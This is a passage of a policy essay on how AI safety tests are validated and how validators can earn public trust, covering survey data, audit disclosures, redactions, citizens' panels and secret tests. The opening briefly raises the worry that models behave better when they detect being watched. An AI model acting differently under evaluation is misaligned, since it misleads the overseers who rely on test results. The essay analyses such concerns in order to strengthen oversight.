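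This complicates the usual worry that models behave better when they detect that they are being watched. A validator that looked only for scores that make models seem better than they are would have missed the gap. It should also examine how models interpret a test's purpose, since two models with the same tendencies could get different scores if one misinterprets it. OpenAI has begun tracking the gap, but only developers have the records of real use needed to measure it. The validator would need a right to those records, or developers would at least need to be required to report any gap above an agreed size.

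A test is easier to withdraw when a replacement exists. At the end of 2002, the OECD deleted its guideline for an animal test that measured the dose that killed half the animals. It had already adopted three alternatives that used fewer animals. AI validators may not have a better test ready, but they should still withdraw a misleading one. They should then list the models that developers released based on its results, and set a date by which those developers must produce other evidence or restore the safeguards they dropped because of the test.

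## What would make a validity judgement credible to the public

Most people will never see the evidence behind a decision to accept or withdraw a safety test, and few could evaluate it if they did. They can only decide whether to trust the people who made the decision. Gaining that trust should not be the goal in itself, because it is worth having only when those people deserve it.

### Being trusted and being trustworthy

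Trust is the public's attitude towards a judge, and trustworthiness is a quality of the judge. Doctors trusted heart drugs that were later found to increase deaths in CAST, so trust can be widespread and badly misplaced. A careful panel of scientists that nobody has heard of is trustworthy but does not have the public's trust.

As the philosopher Onora O'Neill argues in *Linking Trust to Trustworthiness*, knowing how many people trust somebody is little help in deciding whether to trust them. Polls about trust are useful to advertisers and political parties, who want to influence attitudes. Someone deciding whom to believe needs evidence of honesty, competence and reliability.

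Good evidence can lead people to trust someone who is not trustworthy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes rational trust, which may rest on good evidence, from trust in someone who really is trustworthy. A reader who checks an auditor's published interests and finds nothing wrong can rationally trust the auditor, but that trust is a mistake if the auditor hid a job offer from the company.

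### How a non-specialist can judge an expert

In a 2011 paper, the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson argued that people without specialist training can judge experts fairly well by considering their competence, honesty, response to criticism, and whether other experts agree with them. Her main example was climate science, where many researchers have published on the same question. Her criteria are harder to apply to a verdict on whether an AI test is valid, because the verdict may depend on evidence that only a few people have seen.

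The public can easily look up assessors' qualifications, but those qualifications have to be in the right subjects. Deciding what a model's virology score implies requires knowledge of laboratory work, measurement, and how to get the best performance out of a model. A famous AI researcher may know only the last. A lay reader can check whether a panel covers all three subjects, but not whether its virologist is competent.

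Lay readers can judge honesty by looking for financial interests and for past statements that turned out to be misleading. The missing answer in Anthropic's staff survey, for example, became known only because METR checked. Readers can judge a company's honesty much better if an outsider can see its records and report discrepancies.

Responsiveness to criticism is probably the easiest sign of credibility for the public to use. A reader doesn't need to understand statistics to see that the judge never answered a critic's objection. By this measure, Anthropic gains credibility for revising its explanation of its cybersecurity incidents and loses some for responding incompletely to Claude's criticisms of its August risk report. But a confident reply can miss the point of an objection, and perhaps only a specialist would notice.

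Agreement among experts is weak evidence if they all relied on the same summary, such as a company's account of its own test, because an error in it could mislead them all. Agreement between separate panels that had seen the full evidence would be much stronger evidence, and disagreement between them would give a lay person good reason to withhold judgement.

O'Neill's third quality, reliability, requires a track record. A validator could publish a list of every test it had accepted, with the date and reason for any withdrawal. If the list showed no withdrawals, the validator might have chosen its tests well or might be unwilling to admit mistakes.

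People are right to be wary of an institution that offers no evidence that it is trustworthy. *Trust in Institutions and Governance* (2020) recommends policies that make institutions more trustworthy and signal this reliably to the public, and argues that distrust can be warranted where institutions don't adopt them. It adds that warranted distrust is especially relevant to people from groups with a history of oppression. A regulator that responded to such distrust with a publicity campaign would be trying to change public opinion when it needed to change its own policies.

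### Whom people say they trust

Four sets of American surveys asked about AI companies, the government or independent experts:

- Vigers and Lall, in *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security*, report a nationally representative Gallup survey. The shares add up to more than 100%, so people could evidently choose more than one answer.
- Fathom's *Rising AI Use, Rising Calls for Action* (2025) covers 2,036 interviews from 28 August to 4 September 2025. Fathom's *AI Governance* gives results from a later survey, which also had 2,036 respondents, according to Axios' *Americans want AI guardrails but resist key trade-offs, survey finds* (2026).
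- AIPI's *AI Toplines* (2026) gives the answers of 1,007 likely voters on 10 and 11 June 2026.
- Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026) reports a June 2026 survey of 1,690 adults.

| Survey | Question, shortened | Independent experts | Government | Companies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vigers and Lall | Who should conduct safety tests before release? | 72% | 48% | 37% |
| Fathom, 2025 | How much do you trust each to ensure that AI has proper guardrails? | 56% | 42% (federal agencies) | 50% |
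| Fathom, 2026 | Whom do you trust to govern AI? | 71% | 51% (federal agencies) | 61% |
| AIPI | Who should set safety standards and check that companies meet them? | Not offered | 62% | 24% |
| Verasight | Who should have the final say when the government and companies disagree about safety? | Not offered | 49% | 16% |
| Verasight | Whom do you trust more to determine whether the model is safe? | Not offered | 30% | 14% (Anthropic) |

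Independent experts came first whenever pollsters offered them as an answer. Fathom has an interest in that result because it promotes independent verification organizations and sponsored SB 813, but Gallup found the same preference. Fathom's 2025 summary also understates trust in the government. It lists trust in the federal government as 35%, but that figure is for elected officials in Washington. Trust in federal agencies, which would do most of the regulating, was 42%.

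Whether government or companies rank higher depends on the survey question. Companies ranked eight to ten points above federal agencies in Fathom's surveys, but 38 points below the government in AIPI's. Some of this difference may come from wording, because AIPI mentioned that the risks could affect the public and national security. The questions also measure different things, and a person can want the government to have power over AI companies without expecting it to use that power well.

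People also support a type of body much more strongly than they trust any particular one. In Verasight's survey, 89% wanted independent reviewers to examine the most powerful systems before companies deploy them. But when Verasight asked whether people trusted the US government or Anthropic more, at a time when the two were in dispute over the safety of a new model, 56% said they weren't familiar enough with the situation to have an opinion. Party also mattered. According to Verasight's *What do Americans from both parties agree on?* (2026), 38% of Republicans trusted the government more and only 9% trusted Anthropic more.

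Other surveys show the same gap. Fathom's *Independent Verification Organizations (IVOs)* reports that 67% of Americans had a positive impression of IVOs and 17% a negative one, although California has yet to designate one. In Australia, only 9% of people had heard of the country's AI Safety Institute or its National AI Plan, according to Minderoo's *Safe AI Campaign Research Report* (2026). After learning what these were for, most people thought they could be effective.

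Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle (2026), in *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed*, asked 2,000 American adults in spring 2025 whom they would trust most to "manage and operate" increasingly capable AI systems. The most common answer was "none of the above", ahead of the government, private firms and various partnerships. Yet 78% rated the importance of monitoring the most capable systems at six or more out of ten. Running AI systems is a different job from judging tests, but these answers suggest that many people want oversight and have not decided who should provide it.

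British surveys leave a similar question open. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *7 in 10 say laws and regulations would increase their comfort* (2025) describes a survey of 3,513 UK residents. More than 75% of them thought government or independent regulators, rather than private companies alone, should oversee AI safety, according to Computer Weekly's *UK public expresses strong support for AI regulation*. Because that answer combines government with independent regulators, it doesn't show which of the two people prefer. CIR Magazine's *Public support independent AI regulation* reports that 89% supported an independent regulator with enforcement powers in a later poll.

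Confidence in governments also varies by country and can change with the party in power. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* found that people in Southeast Asia have the most trust in their own governments to regulate AI, while North Americans and Europeans are more sceptical. Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026) found that Democrats in the United States have become more sceptical than Republicans of the government's ability to regulate AI. A validator that the president could replace at will might therefore lose the confidence of half the public after an election, even if its methods stayed the same.

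These surveys matter for deciding who should have political authority over AI, since the public has a right to a say in that. But they are not evidence of who can tell whether a virology test works. The Americans who preferred independent experts were choosing a kind of institution and had not been shown METR's or SecureBio's record.

### What audit reports leave out

Most published evaluations don't give readers enough information to apply Anderson's criteria. In *Audit Cards*, Staufer, Reuel and colleagues (2025) examined 20 evaluation reports on advanced AI systems, published by developers and outside organisations between 2023 and early 2025. They scored how fully each report disclosed the circumstances of the evaluation, not how good the evaluation was.

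| Information | Reports that gave it, out of 20 |
|---|---|
| Limitations | 18 |
| Assumptions | 12 |
| Evaluators' expertise | 12 |
| Evaluators' access, computing resources or time | 7 |
| A way for the public to send feedback or corrections | 5 |
| Peer review or other quality checks before publication | 4 |
| How the evaluators got the job, their conflicts of interest or their contracts | 3 |
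| What would make the findings out of date | 0 |

Even the three reports in the second-to-last row mostly described contracts with people who served as a human comparison group, not with the evaluators. Of the 21 laws, standards and company policies that Staufer and colleagues reviewed, only eight called for disclosure about the integrity of the process, and only two about evaluators' access and resources. Some evaluators have since become more open, as METR's accounts of its work at OpenAI and Anthropic show.

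Staufer and colleagues propose that every report include an audit card, a standard set of disclosures about the auditors, what they tested and how, their access, their selection and pay, and who reviewed their work. For a verdict of validity, the most useful entry might be one that would let a journalist notice when the verdict no longer held, which every report left out.

Staufer and colleagues acknowledge that audit cards have limits. Outsiders may be unable to check what auditors disclose, and paperwork might take time that small organisations would otherwise spend on testing. A company could also fill in every box on the card for an audit that tested the wrong thing.

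The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* warns that a badly designed system of outside assessment could overlook the most important ways AI causes harm, neglect the harms that affect people most, or protect AI companies more than people. Disclosing an auditor's interests helps mainly with the last problem. To address the other two, whoever judges a test's validity has to explain why the test covers the right danger, and critics need a chance to reply.

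### Publishing the reasoning, the dissent and the redactions

A judge that publishes its reasoning should state its conclusion, the evidence for it, the assumptions behind it, and what would change its mind. It should also publish the vote and any dissenting opinion. The FDA's statistics office opposed the approval of aducanumab, but a reader could not have known that from the decision alone.

Long reports may still reach few decision-makers. A policy researcher whom Staufer and colleagues interviewed noted that policymakers often read evaluations only at a high level. Many readers will stop at a one-page summary, so it should include the best objection as well as the verdict. Publishing dissent lets a company that dislikes a verdict quote the one panellist who disagreed. Giving the vote alongside the dissent makes this harder.

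Redactions are more difficult, because the reader has to take the auditor's word for what is missing. METR's pilot study of AI agents inside four companies opened with a statement that the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions, except where noted. The companies had no right to approve the final publication, an improvement on some of METR's earlier arrangements.

METR disclosed how much this statement left out. It pointed out redactions only when it judged them highly relevant to the risk, and the companies removed some interesting supporting details without the report noting it. METR also omitted some unflattering claims that it considered neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant. Any company could have withdrawn before approving the use of its non-public information, so a fifth company could have joined, seen an embarrassing draft and left without readers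 knowing.

METR said that it depends on good relationships with companies and had designed the study accordingly. A commenter on METR's post replied that "the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation". METR could prevent silent withdrawals by naming the participants before it starts work, as medical researchers do when they register trials before they have results. Some companies might then refuse to take part, so the rule would work best where the law required participation.

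A redaction statement would be more useful if it also included an assessment of whether the public evidence was enough to support the conclusion. METR gave one when it wrote that it probably would not have been persuaded by Anthropic's original report on its staff survey. Readers can learn more from such an assessment than from an assurance that nothing important is missing.

### Seats for affected groups

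People affected by an AI system sometimes know things that specialists overlook. A panel of ordinary users might have noticed early that machine-written test questions are less varied than real people's. In New York, older or disabled job applicants could have told the city that its impact ratio did not cover them. Seats on a validator's panel would give such people a chance to object before the test became official.

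A danger such as an engineered virus could affect almost everyone, and no one group can speak for them all. Hospital staff and public health officials would be reasonable representatives because they would have to deal with an outbreak. So would biologists, because an overcautious filter might block their legitimate questions. Together, these groups would represent both sides of the trade-off between misses and false alarms.

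Giving the public a seat on the panel can easily be a token gesture. One public member in seven can't win a vote alone, may have to take a day off work to attend, and may not feel able to challenge a statistician. The panel could pay public members, give them their own technical adviser, and let any two of them require a written answer to a question. Even then, they should not have to decide whether a sample was large enough. They should have the most influence over which harms the test must cover and how to weigh the two kinds of error.

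Public demand for giving affected groups a say in these decisions is moderate. In Fathom's 2026 survey, only 43% called community input in AI decisions "very important", compared with 90% for child safety. Still, people preferred shared decision-making to leaving decisions to companies by 53% to 35%. What affected groups know and what they stand to lose are stronger reasons to include them than public demand.

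### Citizens' panels on thresholds

Because a threshold depends partly on values, a government could ask a randomly chosen group of citizens to help set it. The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence, which advises the health service in England on which treatments to fund, used to consult a similar group, a Citizens Council of 30 members of the public. The council discussed value judgements, such as when a patient's age should matter, and left the clinical evidence to specialists.

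A citizens' panel on AI could use the earlier example in which a stricter cut-off prevents one missed danger but causes 18 more false alarms. After hearing from experts, each of 40 members would say how many false alarms they would accept to avoid one miss. If 35 of them gave a number above 18, the panel would favour the stricter cut-off, even if its members disagreed widely about the exact number. If they split evenly above and below 18, the government would at least know that its choice was contested.

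Whoever writes the briefing strongly influences the answer. Axios reports that support for international cooperation on AI fell from 47% to 34% when the question specified that the United States would have to cede control. Organisers should therefore describe the consequences of both errors concretely and let critics of each option review the materials. Organisers also need accurate error rates, which nobody has for the rarest and worst dangers. A panel could still consider several plausible rates and say whether its preference changed.

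A panel of forty people chosen by lot has no mandate to bind everyone else, so it should advise and an elected government should decide. To stop ministers from quietly ignoring the panel's advice, the law could require them to publish a reply, as American agencies must when they reject a test method that ICCVAM recommends.

### Tests that have to stay secret

Some tests would become dangerous or lose their value if everyone could read them. A hacking test might contain unpublished ways to break into software that hospitals still use. An attacker may learn nothing new from a test of ordinary virology knowledge, but developers could train models on its questions until the scores meant little. The American government's classified hacking benchmark is an extreme case because the public can't see the test or the threshold.

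One solution is to let reviewers with security clearance examine everything. They can find flaws that no summary would reveal, such as the impossible tasks in ExploitGym. If 30% of the tasks in a secret test were impossible, a random sample of ten would have about a 97% chance of including at least one, though recognising it could take a reviewer days of work.

The public then has to trust the reviewers, whom the government usually selects. A reviewer who disagrees with the verdict may also be unable to explain why without breaking the law. An independent scientific body should therefore nominate some of the reviewers, and all of them should be free to say publicly whether they agree. Announcing that three of seven reviewers had serious doubts would reveal nothing useful to an attacker.

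Delayed publication works better for tests that are secret only to keep models from being trained on them. Once a validator retires such a test, it can publish the questions so anyone can check them for mistakes. If the questions turn out to be flawed, the validator can review decisions that relied on them, although the developer may have released the model long before. Delay doesn't help when a test reveals an attack method that will still be dangerous in ten years.

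A third approach is to publish the validation method without the questions. The validator would describe who wrote the test, how experts and novices scored, which models served as a reference, and whether higher-scoring models gave more help in a laboratory. Virologists' scores on the Virology Capabilities Test are already public, and they don't help anyone make a virus. Such details let outside specialists challenge the conclusions drawn from a score without seeing the test.

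However, they can't tell whether the questions match the description. The validator could partly address this by publishing a cryptographic hash, a short code that a computer calculates from the test file. In practice nobody can work out the questions from the code, but changing any word in the file would produce a different code. When the validator later released the test, anyone could recalculate the code to confirm that the questions had not been swapped. The hash would not show whether the test was good.

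Each official reason for secrecy applies more to some parts of a test than to others, so a validator should always publish its method and give the full test to cleared reviewers. It should also set a date for releasing any question kept secret only because models might memorise it. Officials who want to withhold the method too should have to explain to those reviewers how an attacker could use the method.

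### Whether openness about weak tests lowers trust

One objection to all this disclosure is that it will make people trust safety tests less. Readers who learn about small samples, redactions and dissenting experts may conclude that every test is worthless and ignore even a well-supported warning. Openness can also penalise the company that practises it. Anthropic acknowledged how tenuous its case for Opus 4.6 was, and a competitor that made no such admission could look safer.

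People should have little trust in weak tests. Anthropic's staff survey deserved little confidence, and readers who discovered this were better informed. They could still accept that the model was safe, because METR had better evidence for the same conclusion. Hiding weaknesses is also unlikely to preserve much goodwill. In Verasight's survey, 43% of respondents already thought AI companies' regulatory proposals were mainly meant to benefit the companies, and only 9% thought they were mainly meant to protect the public.

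But the reply holds only if people can tell weak tests from strong ones. Suppose one test is right 90% of the time and another 60%, and the public trusts both equally. Good disclosure would raise trust in the more accurate test and lower it in the other. Even if average trust fell, people would be better off. If disclosure lowered trust in both tests by the same amount, the objection would be correct.

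Requiring the same disclosures from every developer would keep honest developers from being penalised for disclosing more than others, and would make tests easier to compare. A regulator could run an experiment to check whether the disclosures help people tell a strong test from a weak one. It could show one group only the verdicts from two such tests, show another group the same verdicts with the evidence and objections, and compare how well each group told the tests apart. If the extra information made no difference, the regulator would need to explain the evidence better.
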